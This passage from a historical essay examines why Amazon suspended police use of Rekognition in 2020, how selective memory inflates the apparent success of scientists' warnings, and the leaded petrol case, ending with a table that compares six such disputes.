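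Amazon kept selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software. In May 2019, shareholders voted on two proposals about the software that the company had tried to keep off the ballot. One would have stopped sales to governments unless the board concluded that the technology did not threaten civil rights, and it won 2.4% of the vote. The other, for an independent study of the risks, won 27.5%.

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the market for general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft made a similar commitment the next day. Amazon said it wanted to give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely.

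The protests are the obvious explanation for the timing, since Amazon had resisted the researchers for more than a year and gave way 16 days after the murder. The concession was also cheap. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known police customers, reportedly paid only a few dollars a month. Cities such as San Francisco had begun to ban their own police from using the technology, so the market looked less promising than in 2018.

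The protests are a weaker explanation for why Amazon chose this product. Its subsidiary Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, kept its partnerships with hundreds of police departments through the same weeks. Campaigners had criticised those partnerships too, but over privacy, and no well-known audit had shown that the cameras worked worse for Black people. Ring also mattered more to Amazon's business, so the comparison is imperfect. IBM's letter to Congress is more direct evidence. In it, the company called for AI systems used by police to be tested for bias and for that testing to be audited, which is close to what Buolamwini and her colleagues had been doing.

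The researchers therefore probably influenced what companies gave up, while the protests probably influenced the timing. Amazon's suspension was also narrower than many people assumed. In 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition. Amazon replied that the project did not break its commitment, which covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations.

### Which disputes people remember

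Anyone looking for precedents will find successes more easily than failures. Historians have a reason to ask who first called for a treaty or a moratorium, but a warning that a company ignored may leave only an old newspaper article. As a hypothetical example, if scientists pressed companies 100 times and succeeded 10 times, and people remembered 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they would remember nine of each, and a true success rate of 10% would look like 50%.

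Historians did record scientists' failure to stop the sale of leaded petrol in the 1920s. Yandell Henderson of Yale University and Alice Hamilton of Harvard, both experts on industrial poisons, warned that lead in petrol would harm the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 after workers making the additive died. A federal committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed the next year. For decades the industry paid for most of the research on the subject. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

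In 1930, a historian would have counted leaded petrol as a defeat for the scientists, and in 1984 one might have said much the same about Rowland and CFCs. The OpenAI dispute is far younger than either of those disputes was at the time. People also tend to forget warnings that turned out to be wrong, which makes scientists who issue warnings look more reliable and more powerful than they are.

These cases are too few to separate the effect of good evidence from that of cheap alternatives or a powerful regulator. Still, companies were quickest to make the concessions that cost them least, and strong evidence did not guarantee a quick response. The times in the table run from the scientists' first prominent public demand or warning, except for Amazon's, which runs from the researchers' 2019 letter.

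| Dispute | Demand | Scientists' evidence | Who could compel the target | Time to main concession | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in sprays | Ban | Laboratory data and a calculation | Federal agencies and states | About 4 years | Consumer pressure; cheap alternatives |
| All CFCs | End production | At first a calculation, later measured ozone loss | Governments, through a treaty and national law | Almost 14 years to DuPont's pledge | Expected profit from substitutes; threat of regulation |
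| Recombinant DNA | Pause some experiments, then set safety rules | Plausible risks, no known harm | The NIH for grant holders; Cambridge for private laboratories | 23 months to federal guidelines; about 2½ years to the ordinance | Scientists restricting themselves; fear of legislation |
| KAIST | No autonomous weapons without human control | Press reports and the partner's record | Nobody by law; signatories could withdraw cooperation | About 1 day | The university may never have planned such weapons |
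| Amazon | Stop selling facial recognition to police | Audits of error rates | Legislators; cities could ban police use | About 14 months | Protests over Floyd's murder; rivals' withdrawal; small revenue |
| Leaded petrol | Keep lead out of petrol | Known toxicity of lead; deaths of workers | Federal and state governments | About 70 years to the US road ban | Later health research; cars whose exhaust filters lead would ruin |
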